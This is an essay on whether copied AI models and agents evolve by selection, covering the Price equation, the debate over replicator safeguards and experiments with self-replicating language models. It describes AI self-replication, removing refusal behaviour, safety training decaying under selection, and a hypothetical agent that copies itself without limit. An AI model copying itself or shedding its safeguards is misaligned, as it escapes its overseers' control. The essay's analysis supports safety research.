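# Can copied AI systems evolve, and does cheap duplication make each copy a sovereign actor?

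## What does it mean for copied AI systems to evolve?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, run as many copies as the available computers allow, and change any of them. Organisms that multiply with inherited differences evolve by natural selection, and researchers have asked whether AI systems that multiply in this way will evolve too, and whether the outcome would still suit the people who built them. A second question is whether each copy becomes a sovereign actor, able to keep running and pursue its aims without anyone's permission or support, if copying an AI costs almost nothing. The questions are connected because selection acts on whatever survives and multiplies, so it would affect copies that depend on people for both very differently from copies that don't.

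Qwen3.8-27B is a good example of how AI models are currently copied. The Chinese company Alibaba released this language model in August 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download it. The *Models* page of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows 7.5 million downloads for the original and 1.7 million for a version that another account altered and posted under a name that includes "Uncensored" and "Coder". The Qwen family as a whole had 151,448 derivatives on the site by summer and was gaining roughly 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Counts vary with the definition of a derivative, and Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, is over 300,000.

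### What people copy, and how the copies come to differ

The weights are only one layer of a working AI system. An operator also gives the model instructions, which it processes before any request, and two instances (running copies) of the same weights can behave quite differently because their instructions differ. An AI agent, a model that can take actions through other programs, also has agent software, the code that runs the model in a loop and connects it to a browser or a file system. Many agents keep a memory of notes and records from earlier work. The training recipe is the data, code and settings from which the developer produced the weights. Weights, instructions, software and memory are files that can be copied exactly, but repeating a training recipe usually produces a similar model rather than an identical one.

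Most changes to the weights come from fine-tuning, which means training the parent's weights further on new examples. People also compress models to run on smaller machines, or merge the weights of two models into one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) likens merging to sexual reproduction and finds it much rarer than the other methods.

Two agents that start out identical will have different notes in memory after a month with different clients, even if no one intends it. An operator who copies one of them can include its notes or leave them out. Animals can't pass on what they have learned this way, because it does not get into their genes. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, raises the possibility that a machine could copy its "brain state", after a lifetime of learning, straight into its offspring.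 Biologists call this kind of inheritance, in which acquired traits are passed on, Lamarckian.

AI systems can also do the redesigning themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that advanced systems may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. New AI variants mostly start with a person or program deliberately trying to change something, whereas new DNA variants start as small random changes.

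### Lewontin's three conditions

None of this rules out evolution by natural selection, because the standard statement of what it requires mentions neither genes nor randomness. The geneticist Richard Lewontin supplied that statement. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
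3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to future generations (heredity).

While these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that inheritance can work through any mechanism, including culture, and that individuals need not compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. So abundant computing power would not by itself stop selection among AI systems.

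Lewontin's wording of the third principle is too strict because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith shows in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that only the trait needs to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on. An AI family can likewise spread because of a feature that buyers stop caring about a year later.

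In the essay *Darwin's LLMs*, Turtel concludes that current large language models meet all three conditions for evolution. The essay's evidence is brief, but larger datasets now allow a closer check.

Variation, one of the conditions for evolution, is easy to find among AI models. Hugging Face lists about 3.2 million of them. When Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with their direct descendants, the licence differed in 15% of cases and the task label in 23%. But when a company serves one model to millions of users, it runs many instances of the same file, and these can differ only in their instructions, memory and tools.

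There is direct experimental evidence for heredity. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) grew 25 small family trees from three base models, fine-tuning on a single task at each step. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and a child model inherits this increase even though it is trained on something else. The researchers could therefore use these probabilities to reconstruct family trees without access to the models' weights. When they had the original training examples to test with, their method picked the right parent for 74% of the models, whereas guessing would succeed about one time in six in most of the trees. The researchers knew every member of each tree and every task. They would not have this information on a public site, which limits how well the method can identify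 parents there but does not weaken the evidence for inheritance. Models also inherit flaws. Ogawa and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial prompts, which are optimised to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models.

In the family trees of models on Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found that related models resemble each other more than random pairs do, as one would expect from heredity. More surprisingly, siblings resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation would produce the reverse, because parent and child would differ by one set of changes and two siblings by two. The pattern probably arises because developers all push their copies in the same direction, for example from many languages towards English only. These comparisons use the labels and descriptions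 that developers attach to models, not the weights, so some of the resemblance may come from how people fill in forms. Directed change still fits Lewontin's scheme. Godfrey-Smith holds that selection can operate on directional variation, even variation already directed at an improvement, though selection then explains less of the result. Heredity requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than random members of their generations.

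Models reproduce at enormously different rates. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. It is harder to show that the models' own features cause this gap. A famous maker's name or a lucky release date would also produce one, and a trait that spreads only because it happened to be in a lucky model is drifting, not under selection. Downloads are also a noisy measure. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) warned that automated systems inflate the counts for small ones. Still, people do choose models by price, size and test scores, so these features very likely have some effect on the totals.

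### Selection by users and companies

In nearly all of these cases, people do the selecting. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track the use of about 1,500 leading open language models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. The population changed because many developers and companies, each for their own reasons, downloaded some models rather than others.

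Godfrey-Smith thinks it makes no theoretical difference within biology whether selection by people is called breeding or natural selection, and points out that preference and choice also drive many cases of "natural" selection. Harris includes human choice in the mathematical model by defining an AI program's fitness as the amount of computing power that people allot to its descendants.

Turtel answers the related objection that AI systems cannot evolve because they do not copy themselves by citing the biologist Richard Dawkins, who defined a replicator as "any entity in the universe of which copies are made". This definition does not specify who or what does the copying. Viruses cannot reproduce outside a host cell, yet they evolve faster than most cellular life. Lewontin's paper describes a simpler case, in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a vessel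 with the raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, and some of these took over. In the presence of a chemical that slows the copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 for the original type; without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The molecules took no action, and people had supplied the enzyme, but the molecules could still evolve because their features affected how often the enzyme copied them. AI models can evolve in the same way if their features affect how often people copy them.

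Dependence on people affects who controls selection. A breeder can change which traits to select for, and a company can stop running a model. In a separate argument, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks claimed in 2023 that the choices of many competing companies would nonetheless favour systems that serve themselves.

The idea is much older than computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed Cellarius. Butler proposed that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection had done for animals and plants. His example was the pocket watch, a smaller descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century that might one day drive clocks to extinction. He recognized that machines depended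 entirely on people to reproduce, and wrote that this would always be so. But a page later he conceded that machines might acquire reproductive organs after all, since people have an interest in giving them some. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell from the letter how seriously Butler meant this, but the mechanism he described, selection through usefulness to people, now operates on Hugging Face.

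### The Price equation

How much does a population change when one variant leaves more copies than another? George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a formula for this in 1970. In its simple form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is some numerical trait of each system, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a system leaves divided by the average number across all systems. Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

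Suppose there are 100 AI systems, 90 of type A and 10 of type B. Each A leaves 1 copy and each B leaves 1.1 on average, perhaps because customers renew B slightly more often. The next generation has 90 A's and 11 B's, so B's share has risen from 10% to 11/101, or 10.9%. If z is 1 for a B and 0 for an A, B's share is the average of z. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses the same coding.

The equation gives the same answer. The average number of copies is 1.01, so B's relative fitness is 1.1/1.01, about 1.089. Only the B's contribute to the average of w times z, which is 0.1 × 1.089 = 0.1089. Relative fitness always averages 1, so we subtract 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The difference is 0.0089, or 0.89 percentage points.

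In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. If all 100 systems are identical, the variance is zero and so is the change, however many copies anyone makes. The change is also zero if A's and B's leave the same number of copies each, because the slope is then zero.

The simple form takes for granted that copies keep their parent's type. Gardner's full version has a second term for cases where they do not:

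Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In the second term, Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and E means the average over all parents. Suppose a system is a B because of something in its memory, and the operator wipes that memory before copying. Every new system starts blank, and one in ten picks up the useful memory afresh, whatever its parent was. The B's still leave more copies, so the first term is still +0.0089. But most offspring of B's are A's, and a few offspring of A's are B's, so the second term is exactly −0.0089 and the share of B's stays at 10%. If the operator had copied the memory along with the weights, the share would have grown, which is why it matters which layers of a system get copied.

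Critics have called the equation empty because it follows from the definitions of its terms and cannot predict anything about a particular population. Gardner accepts that it makes no predictions and values it as a definition of selection. His view seems right for AI as well. The equation cannot explain why customers renew B or predict whether they will continue.

If they do go on, a 10% advantage takes B to half the population after about 23 rounds of copying and past 99% after 72. But B was there from the beginning, so this is sorting, a change in the shares of existing variants. Harris derives from the same equation that, without new variants, average fitness rises only to the level of the fittest type already present. For selection to build complex new traits, further conditions are needed besides Lewontin's three.

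## Are copying, differences and competition enough for evolution?

The dispute over these further conditions goes back at least to January 2004. In the mailing-list thread *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, the technologist Perry Metzger argued that people could not get rid of Darwinian evolution any more than they could get rid of gravitation. He said selection pressure exists whenever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics (Metzger 2004). If so, AI systems that compete for customers and computing power will evolve regardless of what their makers intend.

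Metzger was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who returned to the subject in a 2007 blog post, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Yudkowsky mainly asked how much selection pressure there would be, and he used the Price equation to show that in some cases there would be almost none.

Metzger's rule is too loose even for sorting, because it omits differential fitness, one of Lewontin's three conditions. Ten AI companies could compete for chips and build each new model from the one before, but if a lottery decided who got the chips, there would be no selection for any feature of the models. More recent arguments include the missing condition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes Lewontin's conditions in Godfrey-Smith's more precise form as sufficient for a trait to evolve.

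They are sufficient for a trait to become more common. Yudkowsky was asking about cumulative selection, which acts on inherited differences over many generations and can build complex traits that did not exist before. He wrote that evolution can do this if:

1. there are entities that replicate;
2. their characteristics vary substantially;
3. their rates of reproduction vary substantially;
4. the characteristics and reproduction stay correlated;
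5. offspring inherit the characteristics faithfully over many generations;
6. new individuals frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population;
7. all this continues through many repetitions.

### How long a useful change takes to spread

Suppose that operators decide in each cycle which AI agents to copy and which to delete, and that 1% of the agents belong to a variant that leaves 10% more copies per cycle than the others. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% each cycle. To make up 99% of the population, the variant has to reach a ratio of 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times higher. That takes 97 cycles, or just under two years if operators decide once a week.

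Yudkowsky's own example is a gene whose bearers have 3% more offspring. It takes 768 generations to spread. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a post from the same month, gives the population size behind this number, 100,000, and the formula:

generations = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the size of the population, s is the advantage (0.03) and ln is the natural logarithm. The reasoning is the same as for the AI agents, except that the gene starts in a single individual. The ratio of individuals with the gene to those without it has to rise from about 1/N to about N, which is a factor of N². Making the population five times as large adds only 107 generations, but halving the advantage doubles the time.

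Most useful mutations never spread through the whole population, because their first bearer may be unlucky. The chance that a new one does is about 2s, which is 6% in this example. AI developers can avoid most of that risk by starting a new variant on thousands of machines at once.

Complex traits take far longer to evolve because their parts have to spread one after another. Suppose gene B gives an advantage of 5%, but only to organisms that also carry gene A. While A is present in 1% of the population, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. So A has to become common first, which may take a thousand generations. Then B can spread, followed by a third gene that is useful only alongside both. One such takeover is sorting, while cumulative selection needs a long series of them, with new variants arriving along the way.

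All these figures assume that a variant spreads only by outbreeding the others. *Evolutions Are Stupid* contrasts this with a market economy, where investors move money into a successful business and competitors imitate it. AI agents are closer to the businesses. An operator who notices that one variant earns more can replace all the others with copies of it the same evening instead of waiting 97 cycles. But then the whole population is identical, and selection has no further effect until a new variant appears.

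### Variation and unequal reproduction

AI models meet the first condition, replication, if copying by people counts, as it should. Whether they vary enough depends on the population. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems don't naturally contain heritable variation, because many models are monolithic entities that cannot generate it. This fairly describes a million instances running from one file, but not the derivatives on Hugging Face, where developers create new variation every day.

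A steady supply of new variation matters because selection uses variation up. Yudkowsky made this point in 2004, and Metzger replied that he saw billions of species instead. The Price equation supports Yudkowsky on the effect of selection alone. When the 10% better variant makes up half the population, it gains 2.4 percentage points in one cycle. At 99%, it gains less than a tenth of a point because hardly any variation is left. Life has stayed diverse partly because mutation keeps adding differences, and a LessWrong summary of Yudkowsky's post lists "continuing sources of new variation" among the requirements. Metzger also suggested that different histories of experience could provide enough variation to start with. This is plausible for AI agents that keep a memory, if whoever copies an agent also copies its memory.

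Variants must also differ in how fast they reproduce. Metzger thought slight advantages were enough, because they add up through a "compound interest effect". Yudkowsky's counterexample is a nanodevice, a hypothetical machine that builds things, including copies of itself, atom by atom. The normal device makes a copy every 1,000 seconds, and a variant that needs one fewer carbon atom makes one every 999.99999 seconds. The correlation between being the variant and reproducing faster is perfect, but the Price equation uses covariance, which is tiny here because the two rates are almost the same.

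The variant's advantage compounds, but too slowly to matter. The population would have to double 100 million times, which would take about 3,200 years, before the variant's ratio to the normal devices doubled. After 266 doublings, a single device would have more descendants than there are atoms in the visible universe, usually estimated at 10⁸⁰. Growth would have to stop by then, when the ratio had risen by about two parts in a million.

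Unlike these nanodevices, AI models have such unequal downloads that this is the easiest of the conditions for them to meet. But the inequality has to be between variants. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because members of the species without it benefit just as much. Similarly, an AI agent might earn its company enough money to run twice as many agents of every kind, but its own variant's share would stay the same.

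### A lasting link between traits and success

A trait has to stay useful for as long as selection is building on it. Yudkowsky points out that mutations which are only rarely useful are extremely unlikely to spread, and that complex adaptations practically require constant use. The traits of AI models may not stay useful for long enough, because users' needs and rival models change quickly. A skill may win customers for a few months and then become standard. Low running costs and general usefulness are better candidates, because people will probably want both for as long as they are the ones choosing between models.

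A trait can change steadily across a family of models without affecting how many descendants each model leaves. Laufer and colleagues found that 84% of licence changes between parent and offspring models fit a single ordering, which runs roughly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. But developers made these changes while copying the models, so the changes belong in the second term of the Price equation, the difference between parent and offspring. They don't show that models with permissive licences leave more descendants.

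### Why corporations hardly evolve

Metzger counted companies among the things that evolve. They compete, their resources are limited, some die, and a few reproduce through spin-offs. Yudkowsky objected that spin-offs don't resemble their parents closely enough, because much of a company's character comes from a few senior people and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission".

If each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth remains after four generations, and most of what selection achieved at the start is lost. DNA is copied much more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A useful gene therefore lasts long enough to spread over 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can then spread too.

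Companies do undergo selection, since incompetent ones go bankrupt and the survivors are better on average. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible at any given time, so the stars we see tend to be long-lived. But a star doesn't pass its long life on to new stars, and no astronomer expects to find intricate internal parts that help stars burn longer. People design the intricate parts of companies, and bankruptcy only removes some of the resulting companies.

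One reader replied in the comments that business plans are what evolve, an idea from Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*. Another doubted that ideas pass accurately enough from one mind to another. AI agents would weaken both this doubt and Yudkowsky's point about chief executives. If an AI agent ran a company, the owners could copy the agent, along with its memory and plans, into every subsidiary. Such companies could pass on their traits much more accurately than today's companies do.

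Exact copying of an AI model easily meets the inheritance condition but introduces no variation. Inheritance is less certain when developers fine-tune a model and others then fine-tune the result. Ogawa and colleagues' family trees show that traces of earlier training survive a few such steps, but cumulative selection would require useful traits to survive hundreds.

### Births, deaths and the number of generations

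In the 2004 exchange, Yudkowsky also said that evolution requires frequent deaths, to free up resources. Metzger answered that many single-celled organisms have no appreciable limit on their life span and still evolve. He was right that selection doesn't require old age, and a growing population can undergo selection without any deaths. But growth doesn't last. Twenty doublings turn one copy into about a million, and in twenty cycles the 10% better variant would go from 1% of the population to a little over 6%. If the available computers can run only a million copies, the variant's share then stays there unless someone deletes old copies to make room for new ones.

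Yudkowsky applies this to "grey goo", runaway nanodevices that turn the whole Earth into copies of themselves. They would then have nothing left to build with, and they are so durable that less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. He finds this lack of later evolution the most frightening thing about them, because nothing interesting would ever happen again.

AI instances turn over much faster, and many last only for a single conversation. However, an instance normally starts from a stored file, not from another instance. If a company starts a million instances from the same file today and another million tomorrow, all two million are siblings, with no line of descent in which changes could add up.

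Lines of descent do form when developers build on each other's models, but they are short. One tree that Laufer and colleagues mapped begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from the original, and only two of those had derivatives of their own. The whole tree covered five generations when the researchers took their snapshot of the site, while a single gene needs 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example.

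Metzger disputed that evolution needs so many generations. He cited Russian experiments in which breeders domesticated wild animals, and said that people had achieved astounding changes in half a dozen to a dozen generations. This is good evidence that strong selection works fast. But the breeders probably relied mostly on differences that the animals already had, which would make the experiments another case of sorting.

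### Exact copying as a barrier

Designers of self-replicating machines can try to prevent evolution by making sure that no altered copy works. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, which grew out of a 1999 workshop on nanotechnology, recommend that any device carrying its own build instructions encrypt them so that a copying error "will randomize its blueprint". A small error in unencrypted instructions might produce a slightly different device that still works, but with this kind of encryption, changing a single bit scrambles everything the device decrypts, so it can't build anything. Errors in assembling a device aren't inherited either, as long as its offspring receive the original instructions.

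A simpler safeguard is a checksum, a number calculated from the instructions that changes if they change. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, suggest that a device whose checksum is wrong should stop building, mark itself for disposal or even destroy itself. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why anyone would bother with encryption if a checksum could be used instead. Another answered that a device may go on working after an error disables its checksum test, but can't read its instructions if an error disables decryption.

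Neither method stops errors that bypass the instructions. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who noted that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky calls such errors prions, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. He doubts these errors would often make a device reproduce much faster.

More broadly, Freitas and Merkle advise designing replicators that can multiply but cannot evolve. Each device should have one parent and be an exact copy of it. The design should be brittle, so that any small change breaks it. They expect brittleness in machines planned by engineers, but not in machines designed by evolutionary algorithms, because those algorithms arrive at designs through the same kind of small changes that should break the machine. They also think a replicator is safer if it cannot learn much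 from its surroundings, pass a versatile memory to its offspring or exchange instructions with other kinds of replicator.

Designers can also keep the instructions out of the device. In a broadcast architecture, a central source transmits the instructions and the device only carries them out. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) recommends encrypting the transmission as well.

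A company that starts every instance from one protected file has something close to a broadcast architecture. It can change the file at any time, and an accidental change in one instance does not spread to the others. Many other AI systems break almost all of Freitas and Merkle's rules. Developers merge models, which gives the result two parents. Agents learn from their work, and operators can copy what the agents have learned. Neural networks are also far from brittle, since fine-tuning can change millions of weights slightly and leave a model that works well. AI systems even have a counterpart to prions. If an agent writes a mistaken instruction in its notes and the next agent copies it into its own, the mistake can spread without any change to the weights.

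Another commenter expected designers to abandon encryption, because devices that must constantly decrypt their instructions and can't adapt to new threats would be at a disadvantage. Encryption also protects only against accidental changes. An engineer with the key can still change the design on purpose, and nearly all new AI variants come from deliberate changes.

### When one step of selection is enough

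The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the most important objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He accepted that the listed conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but argued that evolution can have serious practical effects without producing complex structures. In his example, people unwisely build nanobots that keep replicating until a separate circuit switches replication off. A mutation then disables the circuit in one nanobot's offspring. The other nanobots stop on schedule, but this line keeps replicating. If it doubles every cycle, it has more than a billion members after thirty cycles.

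Nothing complex has to evolve here, because the ability to replicate was there from the start and the mutation only has to break something, which is usually much easier than building it. Bostrom's second example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagined space colonists that use up common resources in a race to expand. Even if such colonists are very rare at first, selection could eventually make them dominant at the frontier.

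Bostrom's objection does not refute Yudkowsky's conclusion about complex adaptations, but it shows that the conclusion offers little reassurance. The grey goo Yudkowsky himself describes destroys the Earth without evolving. Encrypted instructions would probably have stopped Bostrom's mutant, since its fault was in the code. They would not help if all the nanobots had the same flaw in their off switch, or if someone deliberately removed the switch.

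Deliberate removal is the more realistic danger for AI. Developers already try to remove open models' tendency to refuse requests, and post the results as "uncensored" versions. These models still depend on people to download and run them. An agent that could copy itself to new computers and had lost its limit on doing so would be much closer to Bostrom's nanobot, and could cause serious harm without evolving further.

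### Which conditions AI copies meet

AI models on open platforms very probably already meet the conditions for sorting. So do agents with different instructions or memories, if operators copy the successful ones along with whatever made them successful. Identical instances of one file don't meet these conditions.

AI models have the replication, variation and very unequal reproduction that Yudkowsky says cumulative selection requires. They can also be copied exactly, though there is not yet a proven way to preserve useful traits through hundreds of rounds of modification. They clearly lack long lines of descent, and it is uncertain whether the same traits will remain advantageous for long enough. Their complex abilities come from developers and training, much as the complex features of companies come from the people who plan them. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich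 make the related argument that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it.

In April 2026, researchers from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary and two other institutions warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. If agents copied themselves along with their memories, and their copies did the same for hundreds of generations, they would form the lines of descent that are now missing. Metzger instead expected future systems to design their descendants rather than rely on blind mutation. Complex new traits could then appear within a few generations, and selection would determine only which designs spread.

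## Have AI systems been observed to evolve?

Computer programs evolved in the laboratory decades before today's AI models existed. The ecologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra and loaded it with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and occasional errors changed them. Ray (1991) reported in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that parasites, immunity to parasites and cheating emerged from this single ancestor. The parasites were short programs that could reproduce only with the help of longer ones. According to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

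In Tierra, success depended on copying speed. Avida, a related system from 1993, also lets programs speed up their reproduction by solving problems that the experimenter sets, as *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) explains. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues found that Avida populations often evolved complex logic functions that need many instructions to work together. These functions built on simpler ones, which had evolved earlier because selection favoured them too. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. This is cumulative selection in software, but neither Tierra nor Avida kept producing novelties for long. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, attribute this to the fixed instructions and simple surroundings, which eventually left nothing new for the programs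 to evolve.

Language models are different because they don't contain instructions for making another model and normally can't read their own weights. An AI agent can copy its weight file like any other file, but the copy is exact. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) points out that no self-replicator in nature or in Avida copies itself without error. Selection there therefore always has new variation to act on. Training a new model does introduce differences, but it takes vastly more computation than copying 80 instructions.

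Arend Hintze, an artificial-life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, looked for ways around these obstacles. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways a language model could reproduce. In the simplest, which other researchers had already tested, an agent copies its own weight file. Hintze concludes that a lineage of such copies cannot evolve. This is true of the weights, but any instructions and notes that the agent copies with them can evolve.

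### A text that trains its own offspring

Hintze's next method makes copying inexact. Most of the experiments used tiny models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, which learn a single text and almost nothing else. One generation works like this:

1. The parent model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and writes out a text, which Hintze calls its genome.
2. A controlled environment, "the box", runs this text as a program. The program builds a new model with random weights and trains it to reproduce the text.
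3. The box gives the new model the same prompt, and the text it writes is the genome of the next generation.

The text therefore serves as both building instructions and training material, a scheme that the mathematician John von Neumann proposed for self-reproducing machines. Mutations arise in the third step because a language model draws each character at random according to its probabilities, so it sometimes writes a wrong one. A model that has memorized its text well makes fewer errors, so copying fidelity, the share of copies identical to the original, can itself change from one generation to the next.

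In earlier work, language models rewrote programs, including the code of AI agents, but an outside algorithm managed the reproduction. Here the parent's own text builds the offspring. The box plays only the role that physics and chemistry play for a cell, applying the same rules to every organism without ever inspecting a genome. It also blocks the programs from accessing the internet or each other's folders, which protects the host computer and stops an offspring from simply taking its parent's weight file.

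Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the first genome and ran the experiments under Hintze's supervision. Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. All the others failed, because nearly any error in program code is fatal. One, for instance, saved its finished model under a misspelled file name.

To test whether harmless errors are inherited, Hintze added comments to the genome. The computer copies these comments but ignores them when it runs the program. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs" in a comment. All 20 of its children had the error, and so did all 20 children of one of them. Even these tiny models therefore meet Lewontin's condition of heredity.

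Hintze tested which models can write such a genome by sending 34 of them a description of the box and giving most up to five attempts. Five of the nine flagship models and two of the seven open-weight models succeeded, but none of the eighteen compressed models that ran on local computers did. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the nine flagship models, but this time a content filter blocked the request.

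### Selection in a population of 100

The first genome copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement. To test selection, Hintze deliberately used a genome that copied itself poorly, producing an exact copy only about 5.5% of the time. It also contained 48 lines of simple arithmetic that together determined settings such as the model's size and its learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. An error in one of these lines could shift a setting slightly without breaking the program.

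Each of the 100 organisms in a generation received the same computing budget. It first had to pay for its own training, and the rest went to offspring:

number of offspring = (B − C) / R, rounded down

Here B is the budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations, C is the number used for the organism's own training, and R is the number deducted for each offspring, 1 trillion. The ancestor's training used 15.6 trillion, so it could have 24 offspring. The box pooled all the organisms' offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Nobody scored the organisms or selected the best ones. An organism could increase its share of the population only by using fewer operations for training or by producing more offspring that worked.

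Over 16 generations, copying fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms in each generation could reproduce.

Two mutations caused the recovery. Each deleted a line break, which merged two lines of arithmetic into one that the program couldn't read and so skipped. The first mutation made the model slightly larger. Training then took more computation, so its carrier had only 21 offspring, but 12 of them were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. A descendant of this mutant then acquired the second mutation, which raised the learning rate, and 21 of its 25 offspring were exact copies. All 88 organisms that could reproduce in the last generation carried both mutations.

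These advantages are much larger than the 3% in Yudkowsky's example, so two mutations could take over within 16 generations. The population met all three of Lewontin's conditions, and no one chose which organisms would reproduce, so this was natural selection among language models. But it was a single run, and the models became better only at copying themselves. The improvement was also easy to find, because Hintze had deliberately set the learning rate too low and both mutations helped by disabling lines, not by adding anything.

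In an earlier run, the box chose parents in proportion to how quickly they trained. It ignored whether their offspring worked, even though fitness depends on viable descendants. A mutation then destroyed one organism's settings, so it barely trained its model and finished very quickly. The box gave it 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

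### Learning a task while other features drift

Copying oneself is a narrow skill, so Hintze also tested whether such a model could evolve an ability its ancestor lacked, in this case playing a simple game. Blocks fall one at a time, and a player at the bottom has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The player has four sensors with a gap between them, so it can't tell the two sizes apart at a glance and has to remember what it saw. A table of 64 letters in the genome determines what the player does in each situation. Each letter can take 12 values, so there are about 10⁶⁹ possible tables.

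Hintze followed a single lineage because following a population for hundreds of generations would have taken too much computation. At each step, the current organism produced 20 offspring and the box scored their tables. The best scorer that could itself reproduce became the next parent. The starting table handled 47.5% of the blocks correctly, about as many as a random table. After eight steps the score was 80%, higher than any player without memory can reach. The lineage reached a perfect table at step 107, after only about 2,100 offspring and an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

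This is a much better example of cumulative selection than the population of 100, because many small inherited changes added up to a skill that the ancestor lacked. Two features of the design made it possible. The box chose each parent by its score in the game, so this was breeding. Hintze had also designed the genome so that errors were concentrated in the table, at about four letters per offspring, while the rest of the text stayed mostly intact. A model that had simply memorized its genome would have changed the table far too rarely. When Hintze ran the same search using an ordinary program to make the changes, the tables improved about as fast. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can carry an evolving trait, but not that it makes evolution faster.

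Selection acted only on performance in the game, and other parts of the genome deteriorated. At step 2, a mutation disrupted the rule for when to stop training, which doubled the computation needed to make a copy. At step 97, the device that varied the table damaged itself and could no longer produce three of the twelve letters.

Hintze saw the same kind of decay in a lineage whose genome included 100 facts, such as the capital of France. At the start, the model could answer questions about all of them, but the box selected only for accurate and efficient copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

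A third lineage carried a shortened version of *Moxon's Master*, Ambrose Bierce's story about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. The box again selected for copying that was accurate and used few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The story lost its title, many words and about 40% of its length. Selection probably favoured the deletions, because a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy, although Hintze treats them as drift. The misspellings and changes of meaning are better examples of drift. If larger models reproduced in this way, safety training that did not affect their reproduction would probably decay too.

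### Weights that mutate

Training a new model in every generation is slow, so Hintze also tried letting the weights mutate. Each organism inherited its parent's weights and used them to write a program that copied the weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the child. The program also contained a table for the block game, and organisms with better tables had more children. Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, with 100 places per population, and ran them for up to 5,000 generations.

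None of the 400 populations came close to a perfect table. The ancestor handled 50% of the blocks correctly, and the organisms that could still reproduce averaged only 57% to 60%. More and more organisms lost the ability to reproduce, especially at high mutation rates. At the highest rate, about one weight changed per copy, and most populations died out.

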